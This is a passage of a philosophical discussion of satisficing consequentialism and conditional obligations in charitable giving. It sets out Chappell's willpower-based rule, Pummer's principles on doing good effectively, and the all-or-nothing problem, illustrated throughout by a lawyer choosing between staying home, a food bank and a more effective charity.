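The most developed attempt is Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing*. He begins by asking why anyone should be allowed to do less than the best. The plausible answer is that the best is sometimes too much to ask. If so, the theory should limit how great a burden morality can impose, but it has no reason to excuse people for failing to do good when doing it would have been no burden.

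Chappell measures burdens by willpower, the mental effort of getting yourself to do something, such as making yourself go to the gym, as opposed to the physical effort of lifting weights. To show that this differs from a loss of money or well-being, he compares two cases. In the first, you could save many lives by donating a large part of your savings, which you have never considered doing. In the second, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, and by the time you wake and find the payment scheduled, a dream has already got you used to the idea. You lose as much by letting the payment go through as by making the donation yourself, but letting it go through is much easier. Chappell concludes that it is less demanding to ask this of you.

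The rule then has three steps:

1. Find X, the most effort that morality can require of this person in this situation.
2. Find the most good she could do with effort X or less. She must do at least that much.
3. If she chooses to put in more effort than X, she must do the most good possible for the effort she puts in.

Let w(x) be the willpower it takes to do x. Then x is permissible if and only if V(x) ≥ V(y) for every available act y with w(y) ≤ max(X, w(x)). The strict view compares x with every available act, while this view compares it only with acts that take at most X willpower, or at most w(x) if x itself takes more than X.

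The verdict on the lawyer depends on how hard each option is for her. Suppose that staying at home takes no willpower and the food bank takes 5 units. Working for the charity might also take 5, or it might take 8 because she is sick of contracts. With A, B and C worth 0, 1 and 100 as before, the rule gives these results:

| Effort ceiling X | If C takes 5, like B | If C takes 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | A and C permissible, B wrong | All three permissible |
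| At least 5 but below 8 | Only C permissible | B and C permissible, A wrong |
| 8 or more | Only C permissible | Only C permissible |

When B and C are equally hard, B is wrong wherever the ceiling lies. In the top row, the theory doesn't require the lawyer to help at all, but it is strict about where she helps once she has decided to make the effort. The same applies to a donor who finds it no harder to give to one charity than another. Pummer defends a similar principle without assuming utilitarianism. Satisficing permits people to give ineffectively only if giving effectively would have been harder.

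A lawyer who has looked forward all week to seeing her friends at the food bank may need a lot of willpower to go to the office instead. Another may find five more hours at a familiar desk easier. Being tired *afterwards* reduces V, but it isn't a burden in the relevant sense. Chappell accepts an extreme consequence of this. Adam has taken a pill that suppresses his emotions, and he can save either his best friend or five strangers. He knows that if he lets his friend die, he will grieve for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. On Chappell's view, if saving the five really is best and takes no great effort now, Adam must save them. Readers who find that too harsh can count lost welfare as well as effort, a hybrid view that Chappell considers but doesn't favour.

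### Where the ceiling comes from

A ceiling set at an arbitrary height would be no better than Slote's threshold, so Chappell ties it to blame. X is the effort that a particular person must be willing to make, at a particular time, to count as having adequate concern for others. He imagines himself first as a selfish jerk and later as a kinder but still weak-willed man. The jerk needs a great deal of effort to treat people decently, so his ceiling is very high. The kinder man may need only a quarter as much, so his ceiling is correspondingly lower. He is morally required to behave in much the same way at both times. Because the ceiling varies with the person, vicious people can't excuse themselves on the ground that kindness is hard for them.

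It also deals with the lawyer who cancels the transfer out of spite. Someone who wants to prevent good for its own sake lacks adequate concern, so her ceiling rises enough to cover the effort of restraining herself.

Chappell thinks the most serious objection is about personal projects. Training for a marathon takes willpower that could nearly always do more good elsewhere, so the rule seems to forbid it. He replies that we should consider the whole policy, an answer he calls promising but not decisive. Giving up one marathon may be no harder than running it, but never again putting effort into anything except doing good would be very hard. A regular volunteer could say something similar. Missing one Saturday at the food bank is easy, but quitting for good might take more willpower than the rule requires of her. The reply helps someone whose volunteering is a settled part of her life, but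 it does little for a donor choosing between two charities she has just read about.

### Too harsh or too lenient

Slater (2019), in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, objects that the repaired theory requires all supererogatory acts to be efficient, which isn't how we normally judge them. For example, you take your mother out to dinner when you could have stayed at home. You choose your favourite restaurant, although she would have enjoyed hers slightly more than you enjoy yours. Under the repaired theory, you have acted wrongly if both choices take the same effort.

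Weber sets out a version with charities. You decide to give away all your savings, far more than morality requires. One charity fights hunger. The other does slightly less good, but you would prefer to support it because it funds research on an illness that your late mother spent her career trying to cure. If small preferences don't count as burdens, the two gifts are equally burdensome and giving to the research charity is wrong, which seems absurdly strict. If small preferences do count, the research gift is a little less burdensome and therefore permissible. But then, in a rescue so dangerous that nobody has to attempt it, you may save two people from a burning building and leave a third simply because you don't much like him.

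Slater's example persuades largely because the two charities do almost the same amount of good. If the hunger charity did a hundred times as much, fewer people would find it absurd to criticise the other gift. In the later paper, Slater also suggests a reply for his opponents, that choosing the wrong restaurant may be a minor wrong that doesn't warrant criticism. But Chappell can't easily use this reply, because he explains wrongness in terms of blame. On his account, if a well-informed person can choose the second-best charity without showing any lack of concern, it is hard to see what makes the choice wrong.

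The later paper argues instead that the theory is too lenient. Suppose doing nothing is permissible, but with 5 points of effort you could produce 10 units of good, and with very slightly more you could produce 10,000. The rule permits you to produce only 10, because producing 10,000 takes more effort. Slater returns to Bob to illustrate the problem. If shooting him is a little easier than pushing the sandbag, and both take more effort than morality requires, the rule would let you shoot him.

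Without the murder, this is the lawyer's choice between B and C when C is only a little harder. Chappell wants to rule such cases out by making the ceiling depend on context, so that nobody may do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. But the table shows that once the ceiling X is high enough to cover C, staying at home is wrong as well, and the theory loses the leniency that was its purpose. Slater considers two amendments and similarly concludes that each either still gives unacceptable verdicts or no longer answers the objection that utilitarianism demands too much.

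Weber responds by giving up fixed ceilings. He proposes asking instead whether the ratio of the good an act does to its burden is high enough. This fits the thought that we may refuse a great effort for a small gain but not a small effort for a great one. On a natural reading, it also counts against B, since a little more effort would have let the lawyer do 99 more units of good.

### Three standards at once

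Chappell doesn't offer his satisficing rule as a complete theory. He combines it with the other two views in what he calls deontic pluralism, and he thinks that much of the dispute among utilitarians comes from assuming that "right" has a single meaning. Chappell distinguishes three standards:

- **Most reason.** What we ought to do, in this sense, is whatever we have most reason to do. Here the strict utilitarian is correct, and only the best will do.
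- **Obligation.** An act breaks an obligation if it falls below minimal decency, so that blame would normally be warranted. Here the satisficer is correct.
- **Weight of reasons.** The more good an act would do, the more reason there is to do it. Here the scalar utilitarian is correct, and there is no line to draw.

Under the first standard, the lawyer ought to do C. Under the third, her reason to choose C over B is 99 times as strong as her reason to choose B over A. Neither result settles whether she has broken an obligation by going to the food bank, because that depends on what blame is and when someone warrants it.

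The case of Agnes the scapegoat showed that whether an act is wrong can't depend on whether blaming someone for it would be useful. Chappell compares blame with fear. Looking terrified of a harmless dog might be useful, perhaps to amuse a child, but the dog still wouldn't warrant fear. Similarly, a person warrants blame when her act shows too little concern for others, whatever the effects of expressing that blame. He argues that utilitarians can accept such standards for emotions, just as they accept that evidence determines which beliefs are reasonable. Consequences still settle what anyone has reason to *do*, including whether to say anything to the lawyer.

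This gives the line between right and wrong a meaning that Norcross's argument doesn't challenge. We should prefer Joe giving an extra $500 to effective charities to Jane giving an extra $499, even if only Jane's gift would take her across the line. But crossing it can affect whether Jane warrants blame.

Norcross is wary of building a theory on such judgments. He thinks religions, rulers and corporations have influenced our moral emotions too much for our sense of who deserves blame to count as evidence. He is responding to Elinor Mason, another contributor to the *Utilitas* discussion, who argued that a morality without demands loses the idea of blameworthiness. Mason contrasted an adult who refuses treatment with parents who refuse it for their dying child, and said that in the parents' case the reasons have the force of commands. Norcross replies that those reasons are immensely stronger,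 and that a society may do better if it makes a practice of blaming people who ignore such reasons. He is willing to call callous indifference to suffering "blameworthy" on that basis, but not to treat blameworthiness as a basic moral fact.

His suspicion has some force in the case of giving. We are much more inclined to blame someone who walks past a hungry neighbour than someone who ignores a distant charity. Chappell's explanation is that people notice some needs more than others, and neglecting a need right in front of you shows a greater lack of concern. He uses this to explain why killing is normally worse than letting die. It would also explain why the lawyer who ignores C's distant beneficiaries seems decent, since she has responded to the people whose hunger she can see. But if the two groups differ only in salience, our not blaming her reflects the limits of human attention and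 is no evidence that the distant people matter less.

Ignorance about charities might excuse her, but it doesn't settle whether her act was permissible, because Chappell asks what someone with adequate concern could do *given all the relevant information*. If C would be much harder for her than B, a fully informed and reasonably caring person might still choose B, and she has met her obligations. If C would be no harder, then under his effort rule she has not met them.

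The second verdict fits awkwardly with the account of blame behind it. Suppose her ceiling is low enough that she could have stayed at home without showing inadequate concern, but she went to the food bank instead. She knew C would do more good for no more effort, and passing it over may suggest that she didn't care much about the difference. But it would be strange to think she cares less than someone who stayed at home. A deontic pluralist could therefore keep the idea that obligation depends on warranted blame and drop the requirement that extra effort be efficient. B would then be permissible, though still a mistake by the standard of most reason.

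Some philosophers will reply that the lawyer wants one answer, not three. Chappell doubts that the lawyer's question has only one meaning. People who ask what they ought to do sometimes want to know the best option and sometimes want to be sure they meet a decent minimum. More good is always better, but he thinks there is no further standard for how high she should aim between the two, so she can aim as high as she likes.

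### Goods that well-being leaves out

A value pluralist may dispute the values of 0, 1 and 100 assumed so far. Value pluralists hold that several kinds of thing are good in themselves, such as friendship and knowledge as well as well-being. This is a claim about what makes outcomes good, and it is independent of deontic pluralism, which is about what "right" means. Chappell notes that his effort rule works the same way whatever goes into V. Someone who changes the list of goods must therefore still decide whether to maximise them.

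In Norcross's example of such a disagreement, a dying woman asks her partner whether he ever cheated on her. He did, once, many years ago. Two people can agree that the truth would cause more unhappiness and that a lie would leave her with a false belief. They can still disagree about which is better, because one thinks that only experiences matter and the other thinks that truth or honesty has value of its own. Norcross adds that there is no easy way to settle such disputes.

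For volunteering, the most obvious candidates for additional values are community, relationships and character. An afternoon at the food bank brings together neighbours who would otherwise not meet, and the lawyer gives her help in person. But V already includes the pleasure she and her guests take in each other's company, and any good she does later because volunteering made her more generous. A value pluralist can therefore add only the value that community, relationships and character would have even if they made nobody happier.

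Let E(B) and E(C) be the value of each option beyond well-being. B is at least as good as C only if 1 + E(B) ≥ 100 + E(C), so B's extra value must exceed C's by at least 99. The fellowship of one afternoon would have to be worth at least 99 times the well-being that the afternoon produces, and more if C has any extra value too.

C probably protects relationships and communities too. If it saves a mother's life, her children keep their relationship with her and her village keeps a member. Someone who thinks that relationships and communities are good in themselves must count these as well as the ones at the food bank. If such goods grew in proportion to well-being, C would still be a hundred times as good as B. Character doesn't clearly favour B either, since it may take as much generosity to help people who will never know your name as to help people who can thank you.

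Suppose the lawyer earns $500 in five hours and saving a life costs about $5,000. Her pay from ten Saturdays at the office would save one person. To prefer the food bank on grounds of value alone, she would have to think that ten afternoons of meals and fellowship are worth at least as much as that person's life. Few people would think so if they had to choose between the two directly.

She might reply that the food bank is in her town and that her neighbours have a special claim on her. That is a different view, on which the value of an outcome depends on who is choosing. Chappell suggests that people who reject impartiality should revise their theory of value in this way. Someone who would save one friend rather than five strangers counts the friend more than five times as heavily as each stranger. But the lawyer would have to count her neighbours, most of whom she has never met, a hundred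 times as heavily as people abroad.

She could also deny that community and well-being can be weighed against each other at all. Then there would be no fact about whether B or C is better, and C would not be the best option. But as Kagan's reply to David Heyd suggested, if that leaves her free to choose, it may leave her just as free when a life is at stake and the sacrifice is trivial.

Value pluralism is a more plausible defence of B when C's advantage is smaller. If C does 10 times as much for well-being as B, then for B to be as good as C, its extra value must be at least 9 times the well-being it produces. If C does 3 times as much, the extra value must be at least twice that well-being, and if C does 1.5 times as much, at least half. A pluralist can quite reasonably think that years of shared work in a neighbourhood have a value half as great as the well-being they bring. A pluralist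 who defends the food bank therefore has to know roughly how effective it is, just as the strict utilitarian does.

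## The conditional view: no duty to give, but a duty to give well

Someone who rejects utilitarianism can still think that the lawyer should have chosen C over B. Even if she may keep her five hours for herself, as most people believe, she might have a *conditional obligation*, a duty that applies only if she does something optional. Here, the duty would be to use the hours where they help most if she gives them up to help strangers. A and C would then be permissible, and B would be wrong. Chappell's effort rule also implies this when B and C are equally hard, but the argument for conditional obligations doesn't rely on a theory of willpower. It starts from examples of rescuers who do less good than they could for the same sacrifice.

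### One arm or two

The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the best-known example in 1982. You can make a great sacrifice to save one of a stranger's arms, make the same sacrifice to save both, or do nothing. Parfit thought that the sacrifice might make it permissible to do nothing, but that it would be wrong to save only one arm.

Parfit was writing about population ethics rather than charity. In *Acts and Outcomes*, a later reply to the philosopher David Boonin-Vail, he described the case in two stages. At first you can save one of the stranger's arms or neither. Saving one would be admirable, but the sacrifice is so great that you may refuse. Then it becomes possible to save both arms with the same sacrifice. You may still do nothing. Saving only one arm might still be "saintly, or heroic", Parfit wrote, but it would also be perverse, because you would be letting the stranger lose an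 arm that you could easily have saved.

So the new option makes one of the old options wrong but leaves the other acceptable. This breaks a condition that the economist Amartya Sen formulated for rational choice. If two options are both acceptable when they are the only ones, then adding a third should leave both acceptable or neither. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, treats the arms case as one of several plausible exceptions. The objection to saving one arm is that you could have saved both, which applies only when saving both is an option. A strict utilitarian, by contrast, ranks doing nothing last whether or not both arms can be saved. Parfit accepted that people might reject his ranking, but he thought they could not call it incoherent.

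In another of his examples, nobody has to make a sacrifice. A woman can have no child, have a child with a mild disability, or have the same child without the disability. Plausibly, she may remain childless, but if she has a child, she ought to spare him the disability. Parfit's explanation was that if she remains childless, there is no child whom she has failed to benefit. That can't explain why a donor may keep her money, since the people she could have helped exist whether she gives or not. Most defenders of the conditional view instead say that she may keep it because of the cost of giving.

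Parfit also reasoned that because acting wrongly is worse than acting permissibly, saving only one arm is a worse choice than saving none when both can be saved. This conclusion later caused trouble.

### The child and the bird

In Kagan's example, from his 1989 book *The Limits of Morality*, you enter a burning building and find a child and a caged bird. You need one hand to clear a path out, so you can carry only one of them, and you escape with the bird. Kagan thought this was clearly wrong, even if the danger meant you had no duty to go in.

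This case is closer to charity than Parfit's, because different individuals benefit. In Parfit's case, a rescuer who saves both arms also saves the arm that a less generous rescuer would have saved, whereas here a rescuer who carries out the child leaves the bird to die. The case is less like charity in another way, because the rescuer has already taken the risk when she chooses. McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, thinks this explains why it is wrong for her to save the bird instead of the child. Once she is inside, saving the child requires no further sacrifice, and everyone must save a child when doing so requires no sacrifice. She would have had the same duty if the crowd outside had forced her in. A passion for birds would not excuse her either, since losing the bird is too small a sacrifice to justify letting a child die.

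A donor usually chooses a charity before paying anything. Pummer tried to address this difference in a 2014 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, *Optional whether to give, therefore optional where to give?* One person is drowning in West Lake and 100 are drowning in East Lake, and you have time to launch a boat on only one lake. In his first version, you are 50 miles to the south and must spend $200 to travel to a spot from which you can reach either lake. Even if you had no duty to make the trip, it seems that once you arrive you must save the 100. In his second version, you start halfway between the lakes and pay $200 to go either east or west, so you choose whom to save and whether to pay at the same time. Pummer thought you still had to go east if you went anywhere.

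A commenter objected that the second version assumes what it is meant to show. Someone who thinks that helping is entirely optional will see no reason why she has to go east. The philosophers McMahan and Thomas Sinclair likewise deny that ordinary giving resembles the rescues in which a conditional duty seems obvious.

### Pummer's argument

By 2016 Pummer had a more developed argument. He argued against what he called the Common Assumption, that if you may refuse to help at all, you may also choose any way of helping. He had put the idea to at least 300 people, philosophers and others, and estimated that about half found it plausible.

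Pummer's main counterexample is called Arm Donor. A runaway train is heading for one stranger, and another train on a separate track is heading for a hundred. You can stop a train only by putting your arm on its track, and the tracks are too far apart for you to stop both. Losing an arm is a great enough sacrifice that you may refuse, whether it would save one person or a hundred. You may also give your arm to save the hundred, but he thinks it would be wrong to give it to save the one.

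Pummer derives the last verdict from a principle he calls Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. Its weak form prohibits doing something *much* worse than an alternative that would require no more sacrifice from you, other things being equal. Because the difference has to be large, this form avoids Railton's objection to drawing the line just below the best act. Pummer thinks there may be no best charity, only an "upper set" whose members are roughly equal or too hard to compare, and that a donor who stays within that set does nothing wrong.

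He allows two other adjustments. Philosophers who deny that we must save the larger number of people can replace the strangers with one unit of good on track A and a hundred on track B. Those who think it would be better if more happy people existed, but that nobody has to create them, can limit the principle to acts that fail to benefit badly off people who already exist or fail to protect such people from serious harm.

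The obvious objection is that the view is harsher on a person who gives up an arm than on one who watches 101 people die. McMahan imagines a crowd outside Kagan's burning building. One person runs in and brings out the bird rather than the child. He asks whether she can be the only one who acted wrongly when she is also the only one who did any good. He answers that she can, because she alone could have saved the child without any further sacrifice.

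Pummer answers differently, since nobody in Arm Donor has given anything up yet. He thinks the protest is convincing only if we forget about track B. If nobody could save the hundred, it would be permissible to give an arm for the one. But when the hundred could be saved, someone who gives an arm for the one has deliberately refused to do much better at no extra sacrifice, which Pummer calls "a serious moral failing". Keeping both arms is a reason that justifies letting the hundred die, but someone who gives up an arm anyway has no comparable reason for choosing track A.

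Pummer notes that his argument also works for *expected* good. On that version, his criticism applies only to donors who know about the gap and deliberately ignore it.

### How much a favourite cause can excuse

The weak principle is easy to escape. Pummer counts losses to a person's projects and personal concerns as costs, so anyone who cares even slightly more about the less effective charity would lose something by switching, and the principle would not apply to her. McMahan used this point to defend a philanthropist who was fonder of dogs than of people. If losing her wealth was enough to excuse her from giving at all, also losing the chance to support her favourite cause seemed to excuse her from any duty to help people instead.

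Pummer replied with a variation on Arm Donor. Saving the one still costs you an arm, while saving the hundred costs you an arm and gives you a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one. He therefore considered stronger forms of the principle, which differ in how large an extra cost they ask the donor to accept:

| Form of the principle | Extra cost it covers | Donor who cares a little more about a much weaker cause | Donor who cares a lot more about it | Pummer's assessment |
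|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | Plausible |
| "Still pretty weak" | Slight | Wrong | Does not apply | Plausible |
| Moderate | Moderate | Wrong | Does not apply | Depends on the kind of cost |
| Strong | Large | Wrong | Wrong | Least plausible |

"Does not apply" means only that the principle gives no reason to call the gift wrong. The table also assumes that if a donor cares much more about one cause, giving to another is a great sacrifice, which may not be true.

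Pummer finds it plausible that a moderate setback to a person's projects is no excuse for doing much less good, but he is less sure about a moderate loss of well-being. This distinction is hard to apply to the lawyer, because giving up a project she has worked on for years would probably also make her unhappy. Pummer suggests that we could still separate this kind of unhappiness from losses unrelated to projects, such as pain or the loss of a limb.

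How much more good the other charity would do also matters. Pummer allows that a donor devoted to fighting blindness may give her $1,000 to that cause if another charity would do only slightly more good. He agrees with the philosopher Hilary Greaves that effective altruists should not claim that donors are completely free to choose how much to give but not at all free to choose where. But in the 2014 post he imagined a lifeguard who had worked at West Lake for many years and was deeply committed to its swimmers. He thought even this commitment would not permit the lifeguard to save one person there instead of a hundred in East Lake.

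Another commenter on the post asked about a man who spends $200 on a bus ticket to visit his ailing grandmother. He won't enjoy the visit and is going only for her sake. If people had to be either completely selfish or maximally altruistic, he would have to spend the money on himself or on the best charity. Pummer denied holding such a view. He thought the interests of people close to us, as well as our own, might permit us to do less good. This exception would cover the grandson's visit, but not a lawyer helping strangers at a food bank.

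Pummer's argument is strongest when the charities serve the same cause. A donor who cares only about blindness gives up nothing that matters to her when she picks a better blindness charity over a worse one, so the weak principle is enough to show that she acts wrongly if she knowingly picks one that does much less good. A donor can also divide her money between causes. Even if her attachment to one cause makes it permissible to give part of her money to it, giving all of it may still be wrong.

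Suppose the lawyer cares about hungry people in her own town and not about strangers abroad. Then the relevant comparison may be between serving at the food bank and working the five hours to pay for more food there. If the money would feed many more people, she can't use her concern for her neighbours to justify serving in person. She could still point to the pleasure of meeting them, but whether that justifies serving in person depends on how much she would lose by staying at the office.

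### Ownership and freedom

Pummer separates ownership from personal sacrifice to challenge the common view that donors may choose where their money goes because it is theirs. Suppose you enjoy helping so much that giving away $1,000 would be no loss to you overall, and that the money would save a life. It still seems wrong to keep the money, even though you own it. Now suppose that giving it away would be such a large sacrifice that you may keep it. If you can instead use it to save either one stranger or a hundred, at the same sacrifice to you, your ownership doesn't seem to permit you to save only the one. Pummer adds that the richest people may not be morally entitled to everything they legally own.

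He gives the same reply to someone who claims a moral freedom to do less good that doesn't depend on personal sacrifice or property rights. He doubts that such a freedom exists. If it does, he thinks it is too weak to permit saving one person when saving a hundred would require no greater sacrifice.

Both replies rely on our reactions to the examples, and a firm believer in property rights may react differently. But ownership can also mean that other people must not interfere. On that reading, nobody may take the lawyer's earnings and send them to a better charity, and the state shouldn't force her to give them, but she can still act wrongly in how she uses them.

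### Giving nothing instead

Suppose the lawyer hears Pummer's argument on Friday night, cancels her shift at the food bank, and spends Saturday relaxing at home. If relaxing at home is permissible and working the shift is wrong, she seems to have corrected a mistake.

This raises two worries. The first is that the argument will cause people to behave like this. Pummer thinks most readers will not, but he notes that bad effects would not make the argument false. How donors respond to criticism is a question for experiments. The second worry is that his view *permits* the lawyer to cancel, whatever other people do.

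Pummer offers two replies to the second worry and does not choose between them. The first is to "revise" his view so that switching to A is permissible only for an appropriate reason. If the lawyer decides on Friday that she badly needs the rest, she may stay at home. If she stays at home merely to avoid the wrong of doing B, when she could have avoided it by doing C with the same sacrifice, then A is wrong too and she has to do C. Pummer notes that the philosopher Tina Rulli independently reached a similar answer. The second is to "resist" the worry by saying that she may cancel for any reason, but that cancelling for a bad one reflects badly on her. She would then be like the bystander who diverts a train because he dislikes the person on the sidetrack.

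The "revise" reply has the awkward implication that if two lawyers stay on their sofas, one acts wrongly and the other doesn't, only because of what each was thinking. The "resist" reply avoids this by judging the act separately from the person. But neither reply gives us an answer to someone who is simply unwilling to do C and has no wish to avoid wrongdoing.

### The all or nothing problem

The philosopher Joe Horton gave this difficulty its name in 2017. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child by letting your arms be crushed, or save both children by letting your arms be crushed. Horton observed that two plausible claims about the case seem to lead to an implausible third:

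1. It is permissible to save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. You ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

A bridging principle connects them: if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one. Horton took the third claim to mean that anyone who won't save both children must save neither. If you disliked one child and were willing to lose your arms only for the other, you would then be morally required to let both die.

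In McMahan's more disturbing version, a racist can save a white person at great cost to himself, or save both that person and a black person at the same cost. He is willing to do the first but finds the second repugnant. He ought to give up his racism, but he can't do that in the middle of an emergency. If he must therefore save nobody, the white person dies because of the rescuer's attitudes, and McMahan finds it inconceivable that morality could require that.

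In the lawyer's case, the third claim implies that if she is not going to do C, she ought to stay at home rather than feed anyone. A commenter on Pummer's 2014 post had already raised almost the same objection. Pummer replied that he did not find the conclusion odd, as long as we remember that the better option is still available. By 2019 he thought the conclusion was wrong.

### If you are willing to make the sacrifice

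Horton proposes giving up the first claim for some people. If you are unwilling to lose your arms to save anyone, you may save neither child. But if you are willing to lose them to save one, you can't cite the loss as your reason for leaving the other to die. You therefore ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one. Horton bases this on the idea that we must be able to justify our acts to the people they affect. He makes an exception for anyone with an adequate personal reason to prefer the less good rescue.

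This gives the reluctant rescuer the sensible advice that saving one child is better than saving none. It also means that nobody goes beyond duty by making a sacrifice to help others, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to, and on Horton's view that willingness made it a duty. Horton replies that a person can still go beyond duty in what she is *willing* to sacrifice.

Pummer has another objection to Horton's view. Suppose you and I face the same choice. You are willing to lose your arms but also willing to keep them, and you keep them. I keep mine too, but I would never have considered giving them up. On Horton's view, you acted wrongly and I did not, although we did the same thing and you were more generous. McMahan makes a similar point about someone who would run into a fire for a bird. It is hard to see why her passion for birds should oblige her to run in for a child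 when people who care less about birds may stay outside.

Horton's solution has a surprising consequence for the lawyer. If she is willing to give up her Saturday for the food bank, C would demand no greater sacrifice, and she has no adequate reason to prefer the food bank, then it is wrong for her to *stay at home*. Her colleague, who has never considered helping anybody, does nothing wrong by staying at home.

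### Wrong but not impermissible

McMahan first tries to solve the problem by looking at the order of events. If you make the whole sacrifice in saving the first child and can then save the second without further sacrifice, it is permissible to save the first but wrong to then leave the second. So you are never required to save nobody rather than somebody. But this solution works only when there are two rescues, one after the other. It does not help when one act saves one child and a different act saves both, or when rescuing the bird rules out rescuing the child.

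For those cases, McMahan suggests that an act can be wrong without being impermissible. The racist acts wrongly if he saves only the white person, because he ought to save both. But his act is not impermissible, because it is morally better than saving nobody, which is permissible. Such acts would belong to a third category, neither permissible nor impermissible. McMahan is not confident that this suggestion is coherent.

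Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be wrong but not impermissible, since most philosophers use the two words to mean the same thing. If "wrong" means only that the racist ought to have done something else, the suggestion is easier to understand and resembles Chappell's distinction between what we have most reason to do and what we are obliged to do. But it is also weaker, because a defender of the lawyer could accept that B is wrong in that sense.

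### Next best or nothing

Pummer's later solution keeps the first two claims and rejects the bridging principle. Edward, in *Farewell to arms*, also challenges it. The principle works in some cases. For example, if you may say something nice or say nothing, but it would be wrong to say something nasty, then you ought to say nothing if you aren't going to say something nice. Pummer thinks that examples like this have misled people into accepting the principle in every case.

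In Pummer's counterexample, Hot Death, you can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second button to save the same hundred and prevent another child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. You may surely refuse to press either button. It also seems wrong to press the first, since you could have saved the foot as well by dying the same death. The bridging principle then implies that if you aren't going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die, which Pummer calls absurd.

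Pummer explains the mistake by comparing the options in pairs. Saving the foot as well is better than saving only the hundred children, and you have no justification for not saving it. Saving the hundred is far better than doing nothing, but you are justified in doing nothing because you would otherwise die. So saving only the hundred is wrong and doing nothing is permissible, even though saving the hundred seems the morally better act. Pummer disagrees here with Parfit, who assumed that a wrong act must be a worse choice than a permissible one. Pummer adds that the bridging principle would be implausible even if Parfit were right about that.

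In place of the principle, he proposes *conditional permissions*. Let P be the set of acts that are permissible when all your options are open, and let R be the set that remains once you leave out the ones you are not going to do. Then:

allowed(R) = the morally best acts in R, together with any acts in R that are also in P.

In Horton's case, P contains saving neither child and saving both. If you aren't going to save both, R contains saving one and saving neither. Saving one is better, and saving neither was permissible from the start, so you may do either. If you are going to save at least one child, R contains saving one and saving both, and only saving both is allowed. The same rule gives both the conditional duty to help well and the conditional permission to do the next best thing.

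Conditional permission does not make saving one child permissible overall. A murderer who is going to kill someone ought to do it gently rather than brutally, but he still does wrong by killing gently. Similarly, the lawyer can't make B permissible just by deciding against C.

With more than three options, the rule applies in steps, starting with the best charity. Suppose a donor has no duty to give, and three charities would do 100, 60 and 1 units of good with the same gift. She ought to give to the first or keep the money. If she is not going to give to the first, she may give to the second or keep the money. She may give to the third only if she is not going to give to either of the others.

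In exceptional cases, the lesser act may be worse than doing nothing. Pummer imagines that you could sacrifice both your arms to save either a child's left arm or that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm might be so disrespectful to the child you leave to die that doing nothing would be better. If so, you would have no conditional permission to save only the arm.

The solutions differ as follows for Horton's two children:

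| View | Saving neither | Saving only one | If you are not going to save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict utilitarian, if saving both is best | Wrong | Wrong | Save one |
| Horton, if you are willing to lose your arms | Wrong | Wrong | Save one |
| Horton, if you are not willing | Permissible | Wrong | Save neither |
| McMahan, when only one act of rescue is possible | Permissible | Wrong but not impermissible | You may save one |
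| Pummer | Permissible | Wrong | Save one or neither |

Pummer's solution seems the best of these, because it doesn't make duties depend on a person's willingness or require a new category of acts. But it gives the reluctant rescuer less guidance than Horton's does. On his view, a lawyer who has ruled out C may go to the food bank or stay at home, although going would be morally better. Pummer could reply that this is correct if helping is optional. He also leaves some details unsettled, such as whether it matters that she could still change her mind about C.

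The solution also does not show that the second claim is true of charity. In the cases of the arms and the two children, the better rescue achieves everything the lesser one does. Pummer therefore considers a case in which you can save either one child or five *others*, and you lose your arms either way. He admits that saving the one is less obviously wrong here. But he argues that it would be wrong if neither rescue required a sacrifice, and that an equal sacrifice on each side should make no difference. Anyone who thinks the sacrifice gives the rescuer some say over whom she saves will reject that last step.

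### *The Rules of Rescue*

Pummer developed these ideas in his 2023 book *The Rules of Rescue*, which distinguishes two kinds of reason. *Requiring reasons* tend to make an act a duty, and they are stronger the more people we could save. *Permitting reasons* only prevent a duty from arising. For example, your interest in keeping your legs may permit you not to save a stranger, but it doesn't forbid you to save them. On this account, the lawyer's wish for a free afternoon may permit A, but it doesn't support B over C unless C would be a greater sacrifice for her.

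Daniel Muñoz, reviewing *The Rules of Rescue*, calls the result "effective altruism with a human face". Our reasons to rescue strangers are no weaker when the strangers are far away, when we don't notice their plight, or when we have already saved others. But the burdens of helping, including the inconvenience of always looking out for people to help, add up over a lifetime and strengthen our permission to stop.

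Personal ties can affect how much we must give, depending on how we came to have them. A parent's medical bills can justify giving less to charity, but commitments to a pickleball club can't, because a person is responsible for having joined the club. The lawyer's friendships at the food bank seem more like the commitments to the club. If so, having built part of her life around volunteering may not excuse her from giving as much as she otherwise should.

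The book gives more weight to freedom than the 2016 article did. Pummer now accepts permitting reasons based on autonomy, which let people decide how their own lives unfold, whether or not they would be better off. Someone choosing a career might save more lives as a banker who donates, and be better off too, but she is still permitted to become a humanitarian doctor. These reasons could also apply to a person who devotes her life to a food bank. It is less clear that they apply to the lawyer, whose life will go much the same however she spends one Saturday.

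Muñoz thinks Pummer has not explained the limits of this freedom. Stealing a kidney to save your own life would affect how your life unfolds, yet autonomy does not permit it. Pummer replies that autonomy gives no permission to violate other people's rights, but Muñoz asks why the limit should fall there. He would rather base all our permissions on rights over what is ours, and none on personal sacrifice. He still agrees with Pummer about conditional obligations, on which they have written together, even though his view might seem to restore the argument that a donor may give her own money to any charity she likes.

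Muñoz is less convinced that the numbers count. Pummer argues that the reasons to save two strangers add up and outweigh the reason to save a third, but Muñoz thinks this will persuade only people who already believe such reasons add up. The doubt does not affect Parfit's original case, in which the same stranger could keep one arm or two. It does affect Arm Donor and most gifts to charity, because different choices would help different people. Muñoz thinks that to answer the sceptics, Pummer needs either a stronger argument for counting numbers or a reason for people who don't count them to give effectively anyway.

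In her 2024 review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Violetta Igneski finds the book engaging and its explanations coherent, but thinks they have limited value for readers who do not share Pummer's intuitions or have little patience for hypothetical cases. This concern about method applies to the whole conditional view. Most people probably have firm reactions to Hot Death, but about half of those Pummer asked found the Common Assumption plausible, and they may trust that belief more than an argument about trains.

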